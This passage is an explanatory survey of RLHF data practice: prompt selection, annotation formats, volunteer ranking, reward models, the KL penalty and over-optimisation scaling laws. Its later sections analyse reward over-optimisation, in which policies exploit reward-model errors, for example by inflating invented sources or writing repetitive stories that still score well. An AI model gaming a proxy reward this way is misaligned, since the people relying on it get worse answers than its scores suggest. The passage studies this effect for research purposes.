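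In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They had a model write ten answers to each of about 61,000 prompts and treated a low average reward as a sign of difficulty. They trained the model with DPO on its own best and worst answers. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a model judges the answers, a version of Llama 3.1 8B won 38.9% of its comparisons after training on the easiest 30% of prompts, 34.4% after training on all the prompts, and 33.5% after training on a random 30%. Taking the preferred answers to hard prompts from a much larger model did not help.

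Both results can be right, because a low score meant different things in the two experiments. Shen and colleagues scored answers against a reference, so a low score suggested room for improvement. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, a low score could mean that the task was too hard for the model or that the prompt made no sense. Xiao and colleagues also used far smaller models, and the disadvantage of hard prompts almost disappeared when they used a more capable 8-billion-parameter model.

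Kim and colleagues avoided the reward model's errors by having a program check the answers to their 48,000 prompts. They compared training on prompts with four, five or six requirements, keeping the amount of training data fixed. Even on test prompts with six requirements, models trained on four did better than models trained on six in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the other. In one comparison, the model trained on four met all six requirements 14.8% of the time, against 12.9% for the model trained on six.

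Yu and colleagues used the answers to detect bad prompts. They expected a confusing prompt to produce some very poor answers and a wide spread of scores. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 64 answers to each of 20,000 WildChat prompts, and a reward model scored them. They kept a prompt if its worst answer was longer and scored higher than most prompts' worst answers, and if the gap between its best and worst answers was relatively small. They also had the model write new prompts, using existing ones as examples, and trained it with DPO on each set.

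| Training prompts | Number | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From users, unfiltered | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| From users, selected for diversity | 9,952 | 40.1 | 40.4 | 43.4 |
| From users, filtered by their answers | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |
| Model-written, unfiltered | 20,000 | 49.1 | 38.5 | 40.0 |
| Model-written, filtered by their answers | 18,812 | 60.2 | 42.1 | 42.5 |

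Filtering prompts by their answers raised all three scores with less than a quarter of the user prompts. It also worked on HelpSteer2, where people had rated the answers. Half of those prompts gave a score of 34.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.2 for the full set. The table doesn't settle whether users or models write better prompts, since the filtered model-written set scored higher on only one of the three benchmarks. User prompts did better in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), but the main test there used prompts from the same collection as the user prompts in training.

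More recent results suggest that the benefit of selection varies by model. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) estimated which maths problems would be useful before the policy attempted them. With the number of generated tokens held equal, this helped two of six models, by 1.7 and 0.8 percentage points. Choosing problems by their published difficulty level did not help either of the two models tested. Discarding uninformative problems after the policy had answered them lost 1.8 points, because the discarded answers used part of the token budget. These problems had checkable answers, so the experiment is relevant to difficulty but not to human preferences.

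### When the policy's prompts differ from the reward model's

Reinforcement learning can train a policy on prompts unlike any in the reward model's training data. For InstructGPT, this risk was limited because customers supplied all the prompts for reinforcement learning and many of those for the reward model. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), Nvidia's researchers report that prompts unfamiliar to the reward model often made RLHF unstable, and sometimes made training collapse, because the model's scores were misleading. They therefore took their RLHF prompts from the reward model's own preference data. They also excluded maths and competitive programming, which they trained later with automatic checks. In early experiments, including maths prompts had lowered the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by 2%.

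Reusing the reward model's prompts makes the scores more dependable but limits the range of prompts the policy trains on. Mandal and Sasnauskas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, instead changed the training method to prepare models for a different mix of prompts from the one in the data. When they trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on two others, the new method improved average accuracy, most clearly on reasoning tasks. However, before training a policy on an entirely new kind of request, a developer still needs preference labels for similar requests or a program that can check the answers.

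## Candidate answers and how people rank them

An annotator can choose only among the answers on the screen, so comparisons can't correct a mistake that all the answers share. Choosing an answer also doesn't show how much better it is or why. Before collecting labels, a developer therefore has to decide which candidate answers to show and what to ask about them.

### Ways to ask for a judgement

In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, Lambert describes the choice between rankings and ratings as the largest decision about format. A ranking puts answers in order, while a rating gives each answer its own score. Developers usually train on rankings and keep ratings as extra information.

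| Format | What the annotator does | What the developer gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | approves or rejects one answer | a verdict without a comparison | some people approve more readily than others |
| Pair | picks the better of two | one preference label | no sign of how large the difference is |
| Best of four | picks one answer | three labels, one for each beaten answer | no order among the other three |
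| Full ranking | orders all the answers | a label for every pair | a lot of reading, and labels that depend on each other |
| Strength scale | says how much better one answer is | the direction and size of the preference | groups of annotators use the scale differently |
| Separate scores | marks each answer for several qualities | several numbers per answer | equal scores can hide a preference |
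| Written reason | explains the choice | a sentence or two of text | slow to collect |

People find it hard to agree on the best of several answers. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI project, annotators chose the best of four texts. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. They agreed with the hired annotators on only 38% of texts meant to have a particular sentiment and 46% of summaries.

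A full ranking also puts the losing answers in order. Each of *K* answers forms a pair with *K* − 1 others, and counting this way includes every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

Ranking nine answers instead of four requires reading a little over twice as much text and gives six times as many pairwise labels (36 instead of 6). But these labels are not independent, because someone who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits of information, while 36 separate pairwise choices could carry 36 bits. One mistake can also produce many wrong labels. If an annotator misses an invented fact and ranks the worst answer first, all eight pairs that include it are wrong.

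Ouyang and colleagues ran into this dependence when they trained InstructGPT's reward model. At first they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the model overfitted in a single pass. Each answer from a ranking of nine appeared in eight pairs, so the model could train on it eight times. The researchers then put all the pairs from a ranking in one training step. This stopped the overfitting and saved compute, because the model processed each answer only once.

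Other developers give annotators less to read. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), Wang, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia showed annotators two answers per prompt, down from four in their previous dataset, to reduce mental effort and improve judgements.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the same team, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, asked annotators how much better one answer was than the other. Annotators had six options, from "slightly better" to "much better" in each direction, and a seventh for pairs in which neither answer was valid. The team left out a tie option so that annotators couldn't use it to avoid choosing. Three to five people judged each pair, and in 22% of cases their scores still averaged about zero, in effect a tie. The team dropped those pairs from training. Forcing a choice makes sense if annotators would otherwise skim, but it produces arbitrary labels when the answers are equally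 good. Arena allows ties. Lambert notes that some projects record the strength of a preference but train only on which answer was preferred.

Strength of preference is also hard to compare between groups of annotators. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 judged pairs from over 6,400 people for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Most judgements on general, scientific and coding prompts were near "better" in one direction or the other, while those on multilingual prompts, which covered 13 languages, were concentrated around no difference. Scale AI supplied the annotators for the general, scientific and coding prompts, and another company, Translated, supplied those for the multilingual prompts. The researchers suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger verdicts, but the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, so that the answers really did differ less.

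HelpSteer2's annotators also scored each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. With separate scores, a reward model can learn that an answer is long without learning that long answers are good. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, annotator agreement in the final data was 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness, 0.55 for verbosity and 0.43 for coherence. The team measured this after discarding about half of all the annotations, so the original agreement was lower. Agreement on coherence was low partly because nearly every answer was coherent, which left few differences to agree on.

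Wang and colleagues at Nvidia collected both scores and comparisons for the same answers, so they could test one format against the other. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases, so comparisons capture differences that a five-point scale misses. The team then trained reward models on each kind of data and measured how often the models scored the better answer higher on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2.

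| Training data | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0% |
| Preferences, direction only | 91.5% |
| Preferences, stronger ones weighted more | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness scores, then weighted preferences | 93.7% |
| Direction only, as a written verdict | 90.0% |
| Written reasons followed by a verdict | 88.1% |

The first four results are within about two points of each other, so no format was clearly best, though using both kinds of data helped a little. The test, RewardBench, is also imperfect. Wang and colleagues stopped using it in their 2025 paper because the best models scored close to the maximum and the layout of some maths questions revealed the answer.

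Training the reward model to write out a reason made its judgements worse, which is disappointing because reasons are slow to collect. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, cites a finding that written feedback takes annotators about three times as long as a simple preference. Reasons are still useful for checking the annotators, since someone who writes only "longer and more detailed" may not have checked the facts. HelpSteer3-Preference's annotators had to write 10 to 50 words for every judgement.

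### OpenAssistant's volunteers

OpenAssistant, an open-source project to build a chat assistant, relied on volunteers, whereas the HelpSteer datasets needed a budget for annotators. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how over 13,500 people produced a dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 quality ratings. Volunteers wrote about 95% of the messages.

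The organisers arranged the messages in trees. A tree starts with one prompt and branches into several replies, each of which can lead to further prompts and replies. The website let volunteers do single tasks without having to complete a whole conversation: write a prompt, reply as the assistant, reply as the user, label a message, or rank the assistant's replies. If someone left early, the project kept their finished tasks.

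Some tasks were more popular than others. So many people wanted to write opening prompts that the organisers introduced a lottery, which let only a limited number of prompts continue at a time. When the dataset came out, 52,159 of its 66,497 trees were still single prompts waiting in the lottery, and 10,968 were complete. Replying as the assistant took the most work and often required research, but many volunteers said they enjoyed it most.

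Volunteers earned points for each task and competed on daily, weekly and monthly leaderboards. A reply earned more than a prompt, but many of its points came later, and only if other people ranked it highly and did not mark it as spam. Volunteers could also lose points for bad contributions. Moderators had a "Trollboard" that listed the people with the most complaints and negative labels, so they knew whose messages to check first. They also searched for phrases such as "as a large language model" and banned people who pasted in answers from ChatGPT, though these measures can't have caught every copied answer.

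Volunteers ranked replies by dragging them into order. The guidelines told them to put accuracy and helpfulness first and to ignore length. A reply that admitted not knowing the answer belonged below a correct reply but above an incorrect one. Volunteers could also mark all the replies as factually wrong, which a ranking alone can't express.

Three people ranked each set of answers, and their rankings could conflict. Kilcher and colleagues merged them with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule also called ranked pairs. For each pair of answers, the method counts how many people prefer one to the other. It then accepts these results one at a time, from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted.

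Suppose seven people rank answers A, B and C. Three choose the order A, B, C, two choose B, C, A and two choose C, A, B. A beats B by five votes to two, B beats C by five to two, and C beats A by four to three, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The method accepts the two stronger results and skips the third, which gives a merged ranking of A, B, C even though a majority preferred C to A.

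When three rankings of three replies produce a circle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), every result is two to one, so the order depends on how the software breaks ties. The project's settings changed over time, but those in the paper allowed at most two replies to a message, which reduces the method to a majority vote.

The crowd was large but unbalanced. A few very active volunteers contributed much of the data, and English and Spanish dominated. The organisers attribute the amount of Spanish to publicity from well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning. Of the 270 volunteers who answered a survey, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26.

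### What OpenAssistant's rankings could and couldn't teach

OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked replies that other volunteers had written. InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers written by models, mostly the SFT model but also some policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Kilcher and colleagues at OpenAssistant suspected this difference had weakened their RLHF models.

Their results were mixed when they compared SFT and RLHF versions of the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. RLHF raised its chatbot rating, based on a model's judgements, from 979 to 1,068, and its average on language-understanding tests from 68.0 to 68.5. Its score on OpenAI's general evaluations barely changed, from 0.52 to 0.51, and its programming score fell from 0.20 to 0.15. The researchers wrote that the source of the ranked replies could "at least partially explain" why they did not see InstructGPT's uniform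 improvement, and they planned to test this by ranking their own model's answers.

The hypothesis is plausible. A reward model trained only on people's replies learns to distinguish careful human replies from careless ones. A language model makes other mistakes, such as repeating a paragraph or giving a made-up reference in perfect academic style, and the training data may have no labels for these. But there are other possible explanations. InstructGPT's improvement was measured by people's judgements of its answers, whereas OpenAssistant used automatic tests. Ouyang and colleagues also saw performance on public language benchmarks fall after reinforcement learning, and mixed pretraining text into the training to reduce the drop.

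The quality of the rankings may have been another problem. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on OpenAssistant and another on HelpSteer2, both starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The first scored 79.1% on RewardBench and the second 88.8%. But HelpSteer2 had both paid, supervised annotators and mostly model-written answers, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap came from the rankings and how much from the answers.

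### Whether the model should write its own candidates

On-policy data consists of candidate answers from the model in training or a recent version of it. Off-policy data comes from anywhere else, including other models and people. Reinforcement learning researchers reserve "on-policy" for answers from the latest version of the policy, but Lambert explains that for preference data the term often covers the current family of models. Demonstrations for SFT don't need to be on-policy, because the training doesn't compare answers and is often meant to change how the model writes.

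A reward model is less accurate on answers unlike those in its training data. This is the theoretical case for on-policy data, and it is also why Llama 2's comparisons were collected in weekly batches. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) includes this mismatch in a mathematical bound on the error of RLHF. More labels can improve the reward model's fit to its own data, and labels on answers closer to the policy's can reduce the mismatch. The analysis gives no formula for how many labels to collect. An earlier comparison of training methods, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), recommends collecting preferences on the model's own answers even though they are imperfect.

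The experiment by Malik and colleagues, which Lambert cites as evidence for on-policy data, supports it only indirectly. They used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO. When a reward model started from a model related to the policy and used similar prompts, its exact benchmark score mattered little, and all but the weakest produced good policies. When the starting model or the prompts did not match, the policy did much worse, and even some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve it. This shows that a reward model can be accurate in general and still unsuitable for a particular policy, but the experiment did not test the effect of changing only the source of the candidate answers.

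*CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) uses DPO to train EuroLLM-9B, a European multilingual model, and compares pairs of the model's own answers with pairs from the smaller aya-3B. An existing reward model chose the preferred answers. The largest gain was 3.6 points with EuroLLM's own answers and 1.7 with aya's. But training on seven languages together gave average gains of about 0.4 points with its own answers and 0.2 with aya's. The researchers conclude that the gap comes from which model wrote the answers, not from the answers' quality. The experiment can't rule out quality, though, because the only outside answers came from a model a third of EuroLLM's size.

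A direct test gave very different results for three models. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice...?* (2025), Sun, Li and colleagues trained each model with DPO, either on its own answers or on ready-made ones from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A small preference model labelled both sets. The scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Before | After ready-made answers | After its own answers |
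|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr 7B, after SFT | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Llama 3, which had already been extensively fine-tuned, gained three times as much from its own answers as from ready-made ones. Zephyr gained more from the ready-made answers, and Phi-2 got worse when it trained on its own. The order of training also mattered. After Zephyr had trained on ready-made answers, a second round with its own answers raised its score to 33.3, while more ready-made answers raised it only to 23.8. Sun and colleagues argue that a model first needs varied candidates to learn what people prefer, and later benefits more from high-quality ones, which it can by then produce itself.

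Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that, under simplified conditions, a DPO training step doesn't make a good answer more likely if that answer never appears among the candidates. The limit is less strict in practice because real models can generalise from similar answers. In their experiments, better preferred answers consistently improved the trained model, but the quality of the rejected answers made little difference. If a model's own answers are all poor, a developer has to get some of the candidates from another source.

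People also find it harder to judge two answers from the same model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries from one trained policy, and about 80% of the time when one summary came from a weaker model and the other from a person. Labels are more relevant when the candidates are closer to what the policy writes now, but annotators agree on them less often. HelpSteer3-Preference avoided near-identical pairs by always taking the two answers from different models in a pool of 17.

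These findings make Kilcher and colleagues' explanation more credible, but none of the experiments compares a model's answers with human-written replies. The findings also suggest that human replies could be useful early in training, when a model's own answers are still poor, as long as annotators later judge the model's answers too.

### Community Alignment and answers that differ on purpose

Candidates from different models may not differ in ways people care about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study first released in 2025, gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every candidate is secular, nobody can choose a religious answer, and the data won't show that people disagree.

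To find out how much people disagree, the polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people for the study, using nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and each person saw 20 of them. For each prompt, people chose among four answers in their own language. One was an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers prepared the other three, two expressing opposite values and one balanced between them.

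The analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. The researchers placed each person on both dimensions by averaging their choices. In every country, most people were near the middle, but substantial numbers preferred each of the four combinations of values.

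Twenty-one language models then answered the same prompts in English, and GPT-4o classified their answers. On average, almost all the models gave secular and self-expressive answers. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that 41% of people scored at least that high on both. These people's average preferences fell within the models' range, but the figure doesn't measure how many individual choices matched. The main analysis left out every case in which someone chose the ordinary Llama answer, which may have made the gap between people and models look larger if those people liked what models usually write. The models leaned the same way but less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

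Developers usually obtain several candidate answers by sampling the model repeatedly, with some randomness in each choice of token. The answers differ more in wording than in the values they express. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers sampled this way included one expressing traditional values, and 30% included one expressing survival-oriented values. Increasing the randomness did not reliably make the values more varied.

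To fix this, the researchers had the model write all four answers at once and instructed it to "generate four responses that represent diverse values". Each new answer can then differ from the earlier ones because they are already in the model's context. The paper calls this negatively correlated sampling. The shares rose to 60% for traditional answers and 53% for survival-oriented ones, although the instruction did not mention either kind of value.

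To test whether the extra variety helped training, Zhang and colleagues took prompts from PRISM, an existing preference dataset, and prepared three sets of candidate answers: one from repeated sampling of Llama 3.3 70B, one from 21 different models, and one from Llama with the new instruction. GPT-4o chose the answer closest to a given value, such as tradition, and the researchers trained models on its choices. Models trained on the third set expressed the value more strongly than the original model in roughly 70–90% of comparisons, compared with only about half, no better than chance, for models trained on either of the other sets.

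This tested whether training can pick up a preference at all. GPT-4o labelled the answers and judged the trained models in place of people, so the results don't show that anyone would be happier with those models. The new candidates are also only partly on-policy. Llama wrote them under a special instruction and would seldom give such answers to an ordinary user, but a reward model still has to score the answers the policy gives without that instruction.

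Meta's *Community Alignment* dataset mixes the two kinds. At the start of each conversation, annotators picked the best of four answers, three of them deliberately different and one an ordinary Llama answer. The dataset has 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English, from 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Annotators gave a written reason for 44% of the comparisons. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see whether people disagree about the answers to those prompts.

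The method depends on a model that can write several good answers in the annotators' language. Zhang and colleagues argue that current models have learned about a wide range of values but don't express them by default. This is more plausible for the dataset's English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi than for a language in which a model can barely write one fluent answer.

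## From rankings to a reward model and a trained policy

Annotators supply rankings, but reinforcement learning needs a numerical score for every answer the policy writes, including answers that nobody has ranked. Most developers derive these scores from the rankings using a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind.

### Turning choices into scores

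The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a positive strength *p*. The chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is A's share of their combined strength, so an answer with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. A neural network can output negative numbers too, so Lambert writes each strength as *e<sup>r</sup>*, where the score *r* can take any value. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by A's strength then gives

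$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

The logistic function, σ, turns any difference in score into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Adding ten points to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so a score means little by itself. Ouyang and colleagues shifted InstructGPT's scores before reinforcement learning so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

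Lambert calls the model a useful approximation, not a law of nature. For example, it can't represent preferences that form a circle, as the seven people's votes did in the earlier example. The best-fitting scores there give A a 59% chance of beating C, although four of the seven preferred C.

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, because larger reward models were expensive and sometimes unstable to train. For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y<sub>w</sub>* and a rejected answer *y<sub>l</sub>*, the loss is

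$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose an annotator ranks four answers, and the reward model currently gives them scores of 1.2, 0.7, 0.1 and −0.5, in the annotator's order.

| Pair | Difference in score | Predicted chance of this choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First over second | 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 |
| First over third | 1.1 | 75% | 0.29 |
| First over fourth | 1.7 | 85% | 0.17 |
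| Second over third | 0.6 | 65% | 0.44 |
| Second over fourth | 1.2 | 77% | 0.26 |
| Third over fourth | 0.6 | 65% | 0.44 |

The average loss is 0.34, compared with 0.69 for a model that gave all four answers the same score. The order is already right, but training continues to widen the gaps between scores, each in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice. That probability is 0.38 for the first pair but only 0.15 for the first answer against the fourth. If the annotator had preferred the fourth answer to the first, the adjustment would have been in the other direction, with a weight of 0.85. Labels to which the model gave a low probability therefore change it most, whether they are valuable corrections or mistakes.

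If many people judged the first pair and 62% preferred the first answer, the loss would be lowest at a score gap of about 0.5, and the gap would stop growing there. With a single label per pair, a wider gap always reduces the loss. The model can then become very confident about answers it has memorised, so developers usually train on preference data only once, though Malik and colleagues found that a second pass could help.

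To keep InstructGPT's reward model from overfitting, Ouyang and colleagues averaged the loss over all the pairs from one ranking and adjusted the model once:

$$L = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{(w,l)}\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here *K* is the number of answers, and the sum covers every pair in the ranking. In the example, the combined step changes the four scores in the proportions +0.78, +0.21, −0.25 and −0.74. The second answer's increase is smaller than the first's because ranking below the first partly cancels the effect of ranking above the other two. Averaging also gives every ranking the same weight. The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine count for as much in total as the six pairs from a ranking of four, so a contractor who ranks nine answers per prompt instead of four doesn't gain six times the influence.

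Developers can also use how strongly an annotator prefers one answer. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the difference between the two answers' scores, so the reward model had to score them further apart when the preference was strong. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit had shrunk as the project grew.

### How reinforcement learning magnifies a bias

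With a reward model in place, reinforcement learning looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where π<sub>0</sub> is the starting model, usually the SFT model. The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is the KL penalty, made up of a price β and the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. If the policy writes an answer ten times as often as the starting model did, that answer costs 2.3β points of reward.

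This problem has an exact solution, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use as an idealised form of reinforcement learning:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The policy π\* multiplies each answer's starting probability by *e<sup>r/β</sup>* and divides by *Z* so that the probabilities sum to one. The objective equals β log *Z* minus β times the KL divergence of π from π\*. *Z* does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

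The exponential makes small errors in the reward important. Suppose that 10% of the starting model's answers end with an invented source, and that the reward model scores these answers two points too high because annotators thought the sources looked authoritative. All the other answers deserve and receive equal scores. The share of answers with an invented source then becomes

$$\frac{0.1\,e^{2/\beta}}{0.1\,e^{2/\beta}+0.9}$$

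| KL price β | Share of answers with an invented source |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 86% |

A fault in 10% of SFT demonstrations tends to appear in about 10% of the model's answers, whereas in RLHF its frequency depends on the reward and on β. A two-point error in the reward corresponds to annotators choosing the faulty answer 88% of the time when the two answers are otherwise equal. A milder bias can have the same effect if the penalty is weak. If annotators chose the faulty answer only 62% of the time, the error would be half a point, and at β = 0.1 the policy would still include an invented source in 94% of its answers. Annotators' random mistakes are less dangerous because they don't consistently favour any kind of answer.

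The same formula limits how much RLHF can raise the probability of a rare good answer. If the starting model writes a correct proof once in a million attempts, and the reward model correctly scores it five points above the other answers, the ideal policy at β = 1 writes it about 148 times in a million. A lower β would raise that rate, but it would also magnify the effect of every bias in the reward model. Demonstrations are a more direct way to teach an answer that the model almost never produces.

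Actual training only approximates the ideal policy, because it usually ends after a limited number of steps and the model has to generalise from the prompts it has seen. The formula shows the direction in which training moves the policy and where the policy would end up if training continued for long enough.

### Over-optimisation

The two-point error was constant, but a reward model's errors can grow as the policy changes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports a synthetic experiment at OpenAI that measured this effect. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels. They could then optimise a policy for a smaller model's score and check how the original, or "gold", model scored the policy's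 answers.

They tried PPO and a simpler method called best-of-*n*, in which the policy writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score generally kept rising. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

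The constants *a* and *b* differ between methods and reward models. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), and beyond *d* = *a*/*b* the selected answers are worse than ordinary answers from the starting model. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Noise in the reward model's scores explains only part of this. If the errors were independent noise with the same bell-shaped spread as real differences in quality, half of any apparent gain would be real, so the policy would still improve, but more slowly than its scores suggested. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will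 eventually write answers longer than any the annotators saw.

Larger reward models postponed the decline. The researchers varied the reward model's size from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, keeping the training data and the 1.2-billion-parameter policy fixed, and the gold score peaked higher as the reward model grew. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model.

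*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied newer models with a different kind of reward model, a language model that reads two stories and writes down which one is better. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the preferred one. This judge labelled pairs to train smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each smaller judge then compared pairs of new stories from a policy, which learned from the judge's choices by DPO. The 32-billion-parameter judge also rated the policies on the Elo scale used in chess, which is the Bradley-Terry model in different units.

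Among judges that gave only a verdict, a larger judge helped here too, even when the smaller one was already as large as the policy. A policy with 4 billion parameters averaged a rating of 1,467 over its five best checkpoints when trained with a judge of the same size, and 1,630 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. Doubling the size of the policy and keeping the smaller judge gave a similar result, 1,645. Among judges that reasoned before deciding, the one with 8 billion parameters did slightly better than the one with 14 billion.

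Some of the runs show over-optimisation clearly. In one experiment, a policy trained by a reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501. A policy whose judge had received no training for the task ended at 542. Unlike Gao and colleagues, the researchers found that larger policies peaked earlier with reasoning judges. Policies with 4 billion parameters peaked after about 320 steps, and those with 8 billion after about 130. The researchers suggest that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but they didn't test this.

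A policy could also receive a high rating despite being repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a highly rated policy began with the same line. The 32-billion-parameter judge compared stories two at a time, so it was unlikely to detect repetition across prompts. Annotators who see one pair at a time can miss the same problem.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger KL penalty acted like stopping training early. The policy moved less, but its gold score at a given distance from the starting model was no better. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Raychev and colleagues found that a weak penalty could work better in a short run. When they lowered the penalty's weight, β, from 0.1 to 0.002, the policy's best rating rose from under 400 to over 1,100. A policy held too close to its starting model can't improve much, so developers can't rely on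 a strong penalty alone. They also need to check the policy's answers during training and choose when to stop.

### How many comparisons a reward model needs

Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size performed little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that point, more data improved the reward models and reduced over-optimisation. Four passes over the same comparisons did not improve the gold score, but one pass over four times as many comparisons helped substantially. The threshold comes from models based on GPT-3 and labels without random mistakes, so it is a poor guide to what a project needs today.

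Aouad and colleagues looked for a general rule. They treat the qualities of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. A dataset of *M* comparisons can include at most 2*M* different answers, and the expected quality of the best of many draws grows very slowly with their number. Moving the policy further also has diminishing returns. Together these facts limit the average gain in quality to

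$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows and *p* is the fraction of all answers that would suit a given prompt. If *K* is the smaller term, more labels won't raise the limit. If the data term is smaller, letting the policy move further won't raise it either, and may lead to over-optimisation. The allowed divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

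To test the rule, the researchers had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label between 600 and 300,000 pairs, then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the labels. The best gain in quality closely followed the square root of log *M*. On that curve, compared with the gain from increasing 1,000 comparisons to 10,000, going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds about 88% as much, and going from 100,000 to a million adds about 80% as much. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, but a gain proportional to the number of comparisons fitted badly in every case. The pattern also held when the researchers randomly reversed about a third of the labels.

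The curve is smooth from 600 comparisons upwards, so a threshold at 2,000 seems unlikely, perhaps because the newer reward models started with more knowledge. But each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the datasets ranged from two prompts to 1,000, and the experiment can't separate the value of more labels from the value of more varied prompts. It also used no human labels and didn't train a policy, testing best-of-*n* and a calculation of the ideal policy instead.

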